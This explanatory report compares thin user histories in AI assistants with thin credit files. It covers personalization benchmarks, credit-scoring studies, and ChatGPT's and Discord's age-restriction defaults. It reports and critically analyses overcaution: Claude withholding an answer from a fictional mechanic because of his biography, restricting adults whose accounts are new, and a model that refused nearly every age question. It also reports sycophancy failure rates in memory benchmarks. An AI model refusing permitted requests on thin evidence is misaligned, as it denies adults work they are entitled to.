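Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, tested for both effects. Their benchmark has 500 questions that models can answer only from a user's history and 500 factual questions that the history doesn't help answer. They chose factual questions on topics similar to the user's chats, where confusion was most likely. As they put more of the history into the prompt, factual accuracy fell in all three models they tested, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

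The drop is partly due to the prompt, which required models to answer from the relevant chat history even when that history did not contain the answer. A simulation in the same paper has a similar flaw. Small models playing students scored 10.5% lower on average after lessons from a personalized teacher than after lessons from an ordinary one, but the personalized teacher was instructed to be concise and the ordinary one to explain everything step by step.

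Sun and colleagues also showed that a system can recover much of the lost accuracy without giving up personalization. Their method uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether the user's history is distorting an answer, and reduces or removes the history's influence when the risk is high. For Qwen2.5-7B with retrieved chats, factual accuracy rose from 40.4% to 79.2%, while accuracy on personal questions fell only from 35.6% to 33.6%.

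Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues' *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models on requests that needed a stored memory and on others that a memory should not influence. The median failure rate was 16.5% on requests that needed a memory, 53% on those where a memory from an unrelated part of life could wrongly affect the answer, and 97.8% on those that tested for sycophancy. The last two figures overstate everyday risk, because the researchers searched for requests that provoked failures and counted a failure if any of three answers was bad.

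When the researchers supplied only memories that closely matched the request, the sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%. However, the failure rate on requests that needed a memory rose from 20% to 97%, because the filter removed useful memories along with harmful ones. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) reports that mainstream models are also less accurate than people at deciding whether and how to use a stored preference, with a gap of 40% to 90%.

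Neither benchmark compares groups of users. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured fit, accuracy and differences between groups in the same experiment. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a persona with each question. In one condition, the prompt also included the persona's preferred answer style, which is roughly what an assistant might learn from a longer history. GPT-4o supplied the preferences and judged how well each answer matched them.

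| Test | Fit, style not stated (%) | Fit, style stated (%) | Accuracy, style not stated (%) | Accuracy, style stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25, competition mathematics | 17.0 | 69.1 | 47.7 | 32.8 |
| StereoSet, social stereotypes | 42.9 | 74.4 | 46.0 | 31.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, general knowledge | 41.2 | 69.1 | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| TruthfulQA, misconceptions | 41.2 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 73.0 |

Fit improved on all four tests. Accuracy fell by about 15 points on mathematics and stereotypes, barely changed on general knowledge and rose on misconceptions (TruthfulQA), so better fit doesn't always reduce accuracy. Style instructions may have left the model less room to work through the mathematics.

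The differences between groups don't consistently favour advantaged people either. On StereoSet, Qwen3-4B scored well above average for lower-class personas and well below average for upper-class ones. This result and the mixed results from Fang and colleagues count against a general rule that disadvantaged users lose more accuracy when a model knows who they are. They can still lose more with a particular model and task, as happened with Claude Opus and Alexei.

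These experiments use synthetic personas or artificial tasks. A direct test would follow real users from different backgrounds as their histories grew, and measure how well the answers suited each person and whether they were factually accurate.

### Training models to give everyone the same facts

TriAlign is also the name of a training method that Nguyen and colleagues designed to keep facts constant while the style changes. Several copies of a model answer the same question, each for a user from a different social group. They receive feedback on where their answers disagree and can revise them over up to four turns. Each answer earns a reward:

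reward = truth + a × fit − b × |truth − average truth across groups|,

where a and b set the weights of fit and consistency. Suppose eight copies answer, two are right, and truth is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the penalty is 0.75b for the right answers and 0.25b for the wrong ones. The consistency term alone would favour the wrong majority. With equal fit, the right answers still earn more as long as b is below 2, because they also earn the point for truth.

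The training objective adds each group's total reward to a weighted logarithm of that reward. In the logarithm, a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 counts more than three times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9, while the plain reward counts both rises equally. Training therefore gives some extra weight to the groups with the lowest rewards. The final step trains the model on the recorded conversations, with more weight on answers that led to high rewards.

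When the preferred style was stated, the trained model scored 46.7% accuracy on AIME25, 78.8% on StereoSet, 83.1% on MMLU-Pro and 85.3% on TruthfulQA. Fit also rose slightly on every test. On StereoSet, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 21.7% to 77.3%. Much of that gain probably came from practice, because the training data included StereoSet questions and ordinary fine-tuning had already raised average StereoSet accuracy to 63.3%.

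The two tests without related training questions are more informative. On MMLU-Pro, average accuracy rose by eight points, but the gap between the worst-served group and the average only shrank from 8.1 points to 7.4. On TruthfulQA, the groups were almost equal from the start. The method improved accuracy on unfamiliar questions more clearly than it narrowed the gap between groups.

Its measure of fit also depends on GPT-4o's prediction of what someone with a given age, job or education would like. An atypical member of a group could receive the correct facts in a style that suits the group's stereotype better than it suits her.

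## Thin files in credit scoring

Lenders judged people from short records for decades before chat assistants had memory, and researchers can compare those judgements with what borrowers later did. Studies of assistants often have to rely on simulated users or use another model to judge the responses. Credit scoring therefore gives firmer evidence on whether people with little history get worse treatment, although only part of that evidence applies to assistants.

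### From a credit record to a score

In the United States, lenders report their customers' accounts to three private companies called credit bureaus: Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each bureau keeps a record of a person's loans and cards, the balances, any late payments, and the inquiries lenders made when the person applied for credit. Companies such as FICO and VantageScore use statistical models fitted to past records to turn each record into a score, usually between 300 and 850. The score ranks people by how likely they are to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years.

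A short credit history can lower a score directly, besides making it less accurate. *Credit Scores* (Albanesi and Vamossy, 2024) reports that scoring companies attribute about 35% of the variation in scores to payment history, 30% to amounts owed, 15% to the length of the history, and 10% each to new credit and the mix of account types. US law keeps race, gender, religion, nationality, occupation, salary, age and location out of the models. Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) reports that one or two old missed payments can do disproportionate damage when a record contains little else.

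A person with no record at any nationwide bureau is credit invisible. People who have a record but no score are usually called "unscored". Their accounts may be too few or too new ("insufficient"), or their record may show no recent activity ("stale"). A 19-year-old with a first credit card is much like someone new to an AI assistant, while a 40-year-old who stopped borrowing years ago is more like the man who asks about his tax return every April.

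Whether someone has a credit score depends on the scoring model. FICO requires an account that has been open for at least six months and a report from the last six months, while VantageScore 4.0 requires neither (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, *Credit Access in the United States*, 2026). Someone who got a first card four months ago may therefore have a VantageScore but no FICO score. That score rests on a thin file, meaning a record with too few or too old entries to support a reliable score. A lender sees an ordinary three-digit number, but it is less informative about this person than it would be about someone with 20 years of accounts.

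### How many people have no score

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, published the first official count in *Data Point* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015), which estimated that 26 million adults, or 11.0% of the adult population, were credit invisible in 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) lowered the 2010 estimate to 13.5 million, or 5.8%. By 2020 the number had fallen to 7.0 million, or 2.7%, with a further 9.8% of adults unscored.

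| Share of US adults (%) | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored | 80.7 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| Unscored, stale record | 4.1 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| Unscored, insufficient record | 4.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Credit invisible | 11.0 | 5.8 | 2.7 |

The CFPB estimates the number of credit invisible people by subtracting the number of people with credit records from the number of adults in census data. The sample of records used for the 2015 estimate left out everyone whose record contained only deferred student loans, debt collections or closed accounts, so the subtraction counted these people as having no record. A smaller mistake in the opposite direction was to count people as having a record when it contained only lenders' inquiries. Fixing this alone would have raised the 2015 estimate to 12.0%.

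Most of the people the correction removed from the invisible group were unscored, so the share of adults with a score hardly changed. The distinction between invisible and unscored may matter little to someone applying for a loan. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) counts 7 million credit invisible adults and 25 million unscored ones, and labels only the unscored group "thin file". Together, the two groups make up about an eighth of US adults.

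The corrected figure may still be too low because some credit records belong to people who have left the country. When the number of records is subtracted from the population, each of these offsets a resident who has no record. Bakker and colleagues avoided this problem by linking individual census records to the files of one major bureau. They found that about 9% of people had no file at age 30.

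The 2015 study also found that more than 80% of 18- and 19-year-olds were credit invisible or unscored, and that people under 25 made up over 10 million of the 26 million credit invisible adults. In low-income neighbourhoods, almost 30% of adults were credit invisible and about another 15% were unscored, compared with 4% and 5% in upper-income neighbourhoods. The study estimated that about 15% of Black and Hispanic adults were credit invisible, compared with 9% of white and Asian adults.

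The correction doesn't update these group figures, and the people missing from the original data may not have been spread evenly across groups. The racial figures were also indirect, because credit records don't state race. Brevoort and colleagues assumed that everyone of the same age in a census tract was equally likely to be credit invisible, whatever their race. Bakker and colleagues used each person's own census answers and found much smaller differences. At age 30, 94% of Black people and 93% of people from the poorest fifth of families had a credit file, slightly more than the 91% for the whole population. Black 30-year-olds had 10 accounts on average, and white 30-year-olds had 11. Differences in who has a credit file therefore do little to explain unequal access to credit between racial groups today.

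### How noise alone changes approvals

Suppose two groups have exactly the same distribution of creditworthiness, θ, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. A score captures 80% of the variance of θ in group A but only 40% in group B, perhaps because group B has thinner files. As in the earlier example about letter length, the best estimate for each person is a noisy observation pulled towards the average:

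estimate = R² × (θ + noise),

where R² is the share of variance captured and the noise has variance (1 − R²)/R². The estimates average zero in both groups, but their standard deviation is R, which is 0.89 in group A and 0.63 in group B. Group B's estimates bunch more closely around the average. A lender who approves everyone with an estimate above a cutoff c approves the share 1 − Φ(c/R), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

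| Cutoff | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Qualified people refused, group A | Qualified people refused, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (strict) | 28.8% | 21.5% | 24% | 54% |
| −0.5 (lenient) | 71.2% | 78.5% | 8% | 10% |

With perfect information, the strict lender would approve 30.9% of each group and the lenient one 69.1%. Noise leaves few of group B's estimates far from the average, so it lowers the group's approvals from a strict lender, whose cutoff is above the average, and raises them from a lenient one, whose cutoff is below it.

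The last two columns count people whose true creditworthiness is above the cutoff but whose estimate is below it. They are more common in group B at both cutoffs, even though the lenient lender approves a larger share of group B than of group A. For an applicant with θ = 1, the estimate averages 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and the strict lender would approve 77% of such applicants in group A and 42% in group B.

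These results assume that the lender knows how noisy each group's scores are and discounts them accordingly. If the strict lender took the scores at face value, it would approve 37.6% of group B and 32.7% of group A, because group B's extra noise pushes more people over a high cutoff.

### Why scores predict less well for some applicants

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise*, tested whether real credit scores are noisier for some groups of mortgage applicants. They linked TransUnion's 2009 to 2017 records for 50 million anonymized people to marketing data, property records and lender information. They inferred race and ethnicity from names and addresses and combined all minorities into one group. Low-income applicants were the 25% with the lowest estimated incomes. The researchers counted a rejection when a mortgage lender checked someone's record and no new mortgage appeared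 over the next three quarters, although some of these people may have changed their minds.

Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage, so Blattner and Nelson looked at how applicants handled credit cards, car loans and home-equity credit lines. They counted an applicant as defaulting if, two years after applying, he or she was at least 90 days late on any of these accounts. About 91% of the rejected applicants had some kind of credit account, so this method covers most of them.

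The researchers checked the substitute, default on other credit, on approved applicants, whose mortgages they could follow. Among those who defaulted on other credit, 42% also fell behind on the mortgage, compared with about 4% of those who did not. But only 35% of the people who fell behind on their mortgages had defaulted on other credit. The substitute helps estimate risk in a large group but is unreliable for any one person.

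The main measure of accuracy was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who repays has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaults. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score gives 1. The AUC of VantageScore 3.0 was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. It was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants. These differences of 7% and 9% look small because they include the 0.5 that guessing would give. Measured by how far the AUC exceeded 0.5, the scores were 16% less informative for minority applicants and 22% less informative for low-income applicants.

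A model trained mostly on one group might fit another group badly, so Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group. They used records from 364,979 applicants, with 219 variables for the machine-learning models. They also trained one shared model on data reweighted so that both groups counted equally. The table shows the results for XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

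| AUC | Non-minority | Minority | Gap | Higher income | Low income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.829 | 0.774 | 0.055 | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
| One shared model | 0.887 | 0.840 | 0.047 | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| Separate models | 0.887 | 0.839 | 0.048 | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| Shared model, reweighted | 0.886 | 0.840 | 0.046 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

Separate models barely helped because the same information, such as a missed payment, predicts default in much the same way in every group. Extra training on minority data helped PAFO's simulated users much more, because their histories contained enough evidence of what they wanted. The mortgage applicants' records contained less information about who would repay.

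Albanesi and Vamossy present their results as contradicting Blattner and Nelson's. Their machine-learning model, built on Experian records, raised the average AUC from about 0.85 to 0.91, and it improved most for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled thin files better. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because the better model in Blattner and Nelson's table also helped minority applicants slightly more than others. Its AUC for minority applicants (0.840) was higher than VantageScore's for non-minority applicants (0.829). Better models can make scores more accurate for everyone and still leave most of the accuracy gap between the two groups.

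Accuracy rose with the amount of data in the file. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Blattner and Nelson then sorted applicants' files into nine types, based on thickness, past defaults and the presence of a mortgage. Differences in the mix of file types explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% of the gap for low-income applicants.

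Thinness was only part of that explanation. In the nine-way sorting, a file was thin if it had fewer than nine accounts or less than ten years of history. About 43% of minority files and 30% of the others were thin. Almost all of the difference came from thin files with a serious past default. Thin files with a clean record were about equally common in both groups, at 14% and 15%. Past default was itself associated with less accurate scores, so adding accounts to minority applicants' files might close less of the gap than the comparison by number of accounts suggests.

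The unexplained half of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit records usually omit, did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that unstable incomes make a first default harder to predict for minority and low-income applicants. If so, some of the noise would remain even with complete records.

### What equal precision would change

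To estimate how much noise affects approvals, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a lender who combines the credit score with everything else known about an applicant, weights each source by its precision, and approves people above a cutoff. They needed to know how much lenders can tell about applicants, which the default rate of borrowers who only just get approved helps to show. If lenders knew nothing, these borrowers would default no more often than the average borrower.

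Regulators' examinations of banks provided a way to find borrowers at the margin of approval. Under the Community Reinvestment Act, regulators periodically check whether banks serve poorer areas, and banks approve more mortgages there shortly before an examination. Dividing the extra defaults by the extra loans gives the marginal borrowers' default rate, so three extra defaults with ten extra loans would mean a rate of 30%. The estimated rates were 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for non-minority borrowers, close enough that they gave no clear sign that lenders held minority applicants to a stricter standard. The estimate for low-income borrowers, 13.8%, was much less certain.

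In the fitted model, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of other applicants. The researchers simulated a market in which minority applicants' scores were as precise as everyone else's, without changing their actual risk. Minority applicants' approval rate rose from 37.4% to 45.4%, compared with 54.5% for non-minority applicants. The gap shrank by about half, from 17.1 percentage points to 9.1.

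According to the paper's abstract, equal precision could halve the disparities for "disadvantaged groups". This holds for minority applicants, but the approval gap for low-income applicants shrank only from 17.8 points to 17.0. One likely reason is that noise differed much less by income in the model. The variance of the noise was 1.5 times as high for low-income applicants as for higher-income ones, but almost five times as high for minority applicants as for others. More precise scores also exposed low-income applicants whom lenders had approved by mistake, reducing the share of approved low-income applicants who should have been refused from 9.9% to 5.5%.

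Even perfectly precise scores would leave large differences in credit access. Bakker and colleagues found that in 2020 the average VantageScore was 719 for white Americans and 621 for Black Americans. Among young adults, late payments, often on phone and utility bills, statistically explained about 65% of the gap after the researchers accounted for the accounts people started with. Among people who scored 650, 61% of Black people and 47% of white people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years.

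Noise can contribute to such a difference at equal scores. When a score is noisy, a person's true risk tends to be closer to their group's average than the score suggests. If one group has a higher average default rate, its members will then default more often than others with the same score. Blattner and Nelson reproduced this pattern in simulations where the scores had noise but no bias against either group.

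### How far the comparison with assistants goes

Shrinkage works the same way for loans and letters, so in both cases a short record mainly hurts unusual people, such as the applicant with θ = 1 or the user who wants 500 words. The credit results also suggest a test for developers of assistants. If a separate model for a badly served group closes the gap, the shared model was probably neglecting that group's preferences. If it doesn't, as with mortgages, the group's records may contain too little information, and the developer would need more data about each person. (Lenders have tried to get it from sources such as rent payments.)

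The sizes of the gaps in credit scoring do not carry over to AI assistants. A lender has limited credit to give and must approve or reject each applicant, so a tiny error can change the outcome for someone near the cutoff, while a large one may make no difference to someone far above it. An assistant can write a letter for every user, and the letter gets gradually worse the further the assistant's guess is from what the user wants.

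Errors in lending can also help or hurt the applicant. If a lender overestimates someone's creditworthiness, that person gets a loan, so noise can raise a group's approvals. The nurse in Bologna, however, gains nothing if an assistant overestimates how long a letter she wants. A letter that is too long fits her no better than one that is too short, so no lenient setting would make noise work in her favour.

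Within two years, lenders know whether a borrower has fallen 90 days behind, though only for the loans they granted. The developer of an assistant seldom learns whether its advice worked, such as whether a user's landlord repaired the boiler, and people's ratings of its answers are often inconsistent. Unequal accuracy is therefore harder to detect in assistants, and a developer could overlook a gap as large as the one in credit scores.

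An assistant, however, can ask the user what she wants. A lender could ask applicants whether they will repay, but all of them have a reason to say yes. The nurse has no reason to mislead the assistant about how long her letter should be, and if the first draft is wrong, she can say so and have another in seconds. Laura Blattner told Stanford HAI that a bank could also learn by experiment: "you could give loans to people and see who pays". Each failed experiment would cost the bank much of a loan and leave the borrower with a default on file, while a failed draft takes a minute of the nurse's time.

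This advantage disappears when an assistant decides whether to answer at all. Claude withheld an answer about bombs from Alexei, the fictional car mechanic, because of his biography. That was a yes-or-no decision, much like approving or rejecting a loan. The strictness of the cutoff matters again in such decisions, and a user with a short record may be unable to show that he is above it.

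## Safety restrictions when an account has little history

ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies tighter limits to the account if it estimates that they are. The estimate depends partly on how long the account has existed and how its owner has used it, so the system has less evidence about new users. If it also restricts accounts when the estimate is uncertain, it can withhold some answers from adults just because their accounts are new.

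### From the 2025 plan to ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced its age-prediction system in September 2025. Its chief executive, Altman (2025), put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, and wrote, "If there is doubt, we'll play it safe". OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) said the company would default to the under-18 version if it had low confidence about someone's age or incomplete information, and that adults would have ways to prove their age. The second condition matters most for newcomers, because information about a new account is always incomplete.

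OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) listed four signals: how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. It also restated the policy of defaulting to caution. The restrictions covered graphic violence, risky viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting.

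In August 2026 the restricted version became ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), it applies to users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. It adds reminders that steer students away from ready-made homework answers. At the end of October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026) reported that these accounts would also get narrower answers about weapons and security systems, even in chats that seem harmless.

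These limits don't affect most requests, such as the nurse's letter about her boiler, but they could restrict a locksmith or a crime novelist more. Altman gave the example of a story that depicts a suicide, which he said ChatGPT should help an adult write but not a teenager.

### How missing evidence counts against an adult

OpenAI has not published the probability at which it restricts an account, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose 10% of accounts belong to minors and the system restricts any account with more than a 5% chance of belonging to one. An account with no history stays at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the system restricts it. If an account's history is ten times as likely to come from an adult as from a minor, the odds fall to 1 to 90, or a 1.1% chance, and the account gets the adult version.

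| Adult user | What the history suggests | Estimated chance of being a minor | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Nothing yet | 10% | Teen |
| Long-standing user who asks about taxes | 10 times likelier from an adult | 1.1% | Adult |
| Night-shift worker | 2 times likelier from a minor | 18% | Teen |
| Teacher who prepares worksheets for 13-year-olds | 3 times likelier from a minor | 25% | Teen |

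The system restricts everyone in the newcomer's position, even though it estimates that nine out of ten of them are adults. As with loans, whether poor information hurts a user depends on where the cutoff is set. If the system restricted only users with at least a 15% chance of being a child, she would keep the adult version.

To get below 5%, she needs a history that is about 2.1 times as likely to come from an adult as from a teenager. If each week of ordinary use is 1.2 times as likely to come from an adult, that takes five weeks. Someone who opens the assistant once a month, and reveals as much in each visit as others do in a week, would need five months. But the man who asks about his tax return every April might get there in one conversation, since few teenagers ask about theirs. Getting below 5% depends on how informative the history is, and its length is only part of that.

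The night-shift worker and the teacher, by contrast, are atypical users. Their histories may be long, but they resemble a teenager's, so waiting for more of the same won't help and could push the estimate further in the wrong direction.

### Whether the default still applies

In August 2026, Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* still described OpenAI as choosing the safer version whenever it is unsure of a user's age. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, does not mention this default. According to the page, restrictions follow from a prediction that the user may be under 18, and the signals for that prediction now include general conversation topics. OpenAI may have dropped the default or just stopped describing it.

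The best outside evidence comes from *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates products for children. Testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers. Over seven days and more than 160 chats, they sent about 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged their age.

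If OpenAI restricted every account with incomplete information, these accounts should have started in the teen version. One possible explanation is that a stated adult age counts as enough information. Suppose all adults give their true age at sign-up and a share q of minors claim to be adults. In the example above, the chance that a self-declared adult is a minor is

0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9),

which is below 5% as long as q is below about 47%. Unless nearly half of minors lie, a date of birth alone would get an adult newcomer past the cutoff.

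The result makes it unlikely that OpenAI now restricts every new account until it has enough history. But the test doesn't show how the system treats new accounts in general. It involved a handful of accounts in the San Francisco area, and at least one had a paid subscription, which the system might treat as a sign that the user is an adult. Reclassification could also take longer than a week.

Neither OpenAI's announcements nor its help page gives an error rate. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report. According to The Decoder's March 2026 account of that report, *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would get the adult version.

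This figure does not show how many adults the system mistakes for minors. Common Sense Media puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over a billion, so at least 900 million would be adults. If the system misjudged 5% of them, 45 million adults would be in the teen version, making up about a third of its users. At 1%, the number would be nine million. Lowering the cutoff to catch more of the missed minors would also misjudge more adults.

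An old error rate may also be a poor guide to the current system's accuracy. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested whether three language models could tell the age of children under 13 from recordings. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. During the research, a provider replaced one model with a successor that refused to answer almost every question about age. Stewart and colleagues conclude that developers should test the whole decision process, not just the model. ChatGPT estimates age from account data rather than voices, but OpenAI has also changed the signals it uses for this since January.

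### New accounts and missed warnings

A short history can also leave a teenager with less protection. ChatGPT can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if it detects signs of a crisis. Common Sense Media's testers opened more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each one to a parent. They disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations of up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. The only four alerts in the assessment came from accounts that testers had used for weeks to discuss such subjects.

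Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked, which could explain some of the missing alerts, though some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. The older accounts had also sent hundreds of crisis messages, so the system had many more chances to react. There is too little evidence to separate the effect of history from that of message count, but either way, a teenager who discloses a crisis on her first evening can't count on an alert.

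### Which adults the system may misjudge

Adults have been placed in the teen version of ChatGPT. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adult subscribers and lists new accounts, late-night use and questions on teenage subjects as likely causes, which the journalist inferred from OpenAI's list of signals. No study has counted misjudged adults or compared new accounts with old ones, so the expected harm to newcomers, night-shift workers and occasional users has not been measured.

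The harm a mistake does depends on how easily the person can correct it. To correct one, an adult opens the account settings, selects "Verify age" and completes a check by Persona, an identity-verification company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age, so a night-shift worker has to do this only once.

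In January, OpenAI promised that users wrongly placed in the teen version would always have a fast and simple way to restore full access. According to the current help page, however, adults can verify their age at any time if a new prediction moved them out of the adult version, but everyone else has to check whether the option is available for their account. An adult whose account has been in the teen version from the first day therefore has a weaker guarantee than a regular user who is moved there later.

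The nurse in Bologna might find the check harder than most users do, because in Italy Persona may require both the selfie and the document. A passport or residence permit can qualify, but it must be valid and show her photo, full name and date of birth. If her permit is awaiting renewal and she has no other document, she could be unable to complete the check. *The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (2025) points out that developers are likely to reject a user when the photo is dark or blurry and the model is uncertain. Someone whom ChatGPT restricted for lack of evidence could therefore fail the selfie check for lack of evidence too.

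Other adults have documents but don't want to share them. One user quoted by TechRadar would rather delete their account than send a selfie. People who have seen other companies lose such data may not trust OpenAI's assurances about deletion enough to verify their age and have the restrictions lifted.

### Discord's version of the same rule

Discord, a chat platform, planned a similar default. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explains in *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* that Discord estimates users' ages from how long their accounts have existed, device and activity data, and broader patterns on the platform. Until they verify their age, users Discord knows too little about would get the same restrictions as users it estimates to be under 18.

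In February 2026, after complaints, Discord postponed the worldwide launch to the second half of the year. It promised detailed technical documentation and more ways for users to verify their age, and estimated that it could determine the age of over 90% of users automatically. The remaining users, under 10%, include real teenagers as well as adults with too little history, so their share isn't an error rate.

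Discord's age estimate does not use the content of messages, whereas ChatGPT's can use the topics of conversation. Leaving out messages protects privacy, but a newcomer to Discord can't show that she is an adult by what she writes about. Discord has been more specific about what an unverified user keeps. Its support page lists the account, servers, friends, direct messages and voice chat. The user loses age-restricted content and control over some safety settings. Discord also planned to accept credit cards as proof of age, which would help adults who have a card but no suitable document.

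### When caution is worth its cost

*The Folly of AI for Age Verification* notes that wrongly classing an adult as a minor mainly harms the user, while failing to identify a minor mainly harms the website's operator and society. The minor can suffer most of all. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide. Having to take a selfie before starting a violent role play is a small inconvenience for an adult by comparison.

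A simple formula connects these costs to the cutoff. Let H be the harm that the teen version prevents when the user is a minor, C its cost when the user is an adult, and p the chance that the user is a minor. Restricting the account does more good than harm if pH > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + H).

The 5% cutoff in the example is right if H is 19 times C, which seems reasonable when a serious harm is at stake and the adult can verify her age in two minutes. If she can't verify it, C might be four times as high, which would raise the cutoff to 4/23, or about 17%. A newcomer with an estimated 10% chance of being a minor should then keep the adult version. The case for the cautious default therefore depends on giving people without the usual documents a workable way to lift the restrictions.

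It also depends on how well the teen version works, since H includes only the harm that version prevents. Common Sense Media found that the teen version reliably refused sexual role play. But when testers sent messages that called for crisis help, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% before the August launch to 23% afterward. It is hard to justify placing more adults in the teen version by citing dangers it does little to reduce.

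Fowler wants OpenAI to identify teenagers much faster or to require stronger age checks before anyone gets access. To identify teenagers faster, OpenAI would have to decide from even less history, so it would misjudge more adults unless the signals improved. Stronger checks at sign-up would treat new and regular users alike but would shut out adults without an accepted document. To judge either proposal, outsiders would need the error rates for both adults and minors, broken down by account age.

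A developer could also estimate age only when the answer would matter. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system that decides whether a conversation calls for an age estimate. If it does, the system estimates from the dialogue alone whether the speaker is a minor, and returns a confidence score with the supporting passages. It needs no account history, so even on the first day it could consider a tester's statement that she is 13. The nurse in Bologna could get her letter about the boiler without an age estimate, even if her account was new.

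## Filling the gap with other data

If ChatGPT restricts an adult because her account is new, she may be able to lift the restriction with a passport, which is evidence from outside the account. When someone has little credit history, lenders also look outside the standard record, to what they call alternative data, such as rent payments or bank-account flows. Developers of assistants can similarly use a newcomer's name, dialect or country to guess what she wants.

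### What lenders look at instead

The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) separates financial data, such as deposits, overdrafts and rent payments, from non-financial data, such as a person's college, profession, phone or social media posts.

Bank-account data usually reaches a lender with the applicant's permission, through a company called a data aggregator that collects the transactions. Software sorts them into categories such as salary and rent, and the lender's model turns these into measures of how the person handles money. The Federal Reserve matches some of these measures to the parts of an ordinary credit score:

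| Part of a credit score | Nearest measure in a bank account |
|---|---|
| Payment history | Overdrafts |
| Amounts owed | Size of regular deposits, average balance |
| Length of history | Age of the account |
| New credit | Change in average balance |
| Mix of account types | None |

Someone who opened her first bank account last month therefore has a thin file here too.

Rent and utility payments can enter a credit score when a landlord or electricity company reports them to a credit bureau, or when a lender finds them in the applicant's bank transactions. Lenders get education and employment details from the application form, and their websites can record the type of device and the time of the visit. A model can use any of these data if they correlate with repayment, but the Federal Reserve warns that some non-financial variables have no obvious connection to creditworthiness.

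Lenders can also consider kinds of debt that credit files often omit. According to NASCUS, an association of American credit union regulators, FICO has developed scores that include "buy now, pay later" loans, which shops offer at checkout. FICO compared more than 500,000 people who had opened such loans with people who had not. With these loans included, its scores were modestly more accurate in some uses and no worse in others.

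### How much bank-account data adds

Zhao and Cochran (2025) measured the value of bank-account data in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for FinRegLab, an American nonprofit that tests financial technology. They linked credit files to bank transactions for people who opened a new credit account between April 2018 and March 2019, and used models to predict who would default on the new account within a year, for example by falling 90 days behind. About 2.3% of these people defaulted.

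The researchers compared logistic regression, the usual method for consumer loans, with XGBoost, a tree-based method that Blattner and Nelson also used. The table's last column gives the share of applicants a cautious lender would approve if it accepted a default risk of up to 3%.

| Method and data | AUC | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit file | 0.865 | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, credit file and bank account | 0.868 | 65.7% |
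| XGBoost, credit file | 0.883 | 67.7% |
| XGBoost, credit file and bank account | 0.885 | 68.2% |

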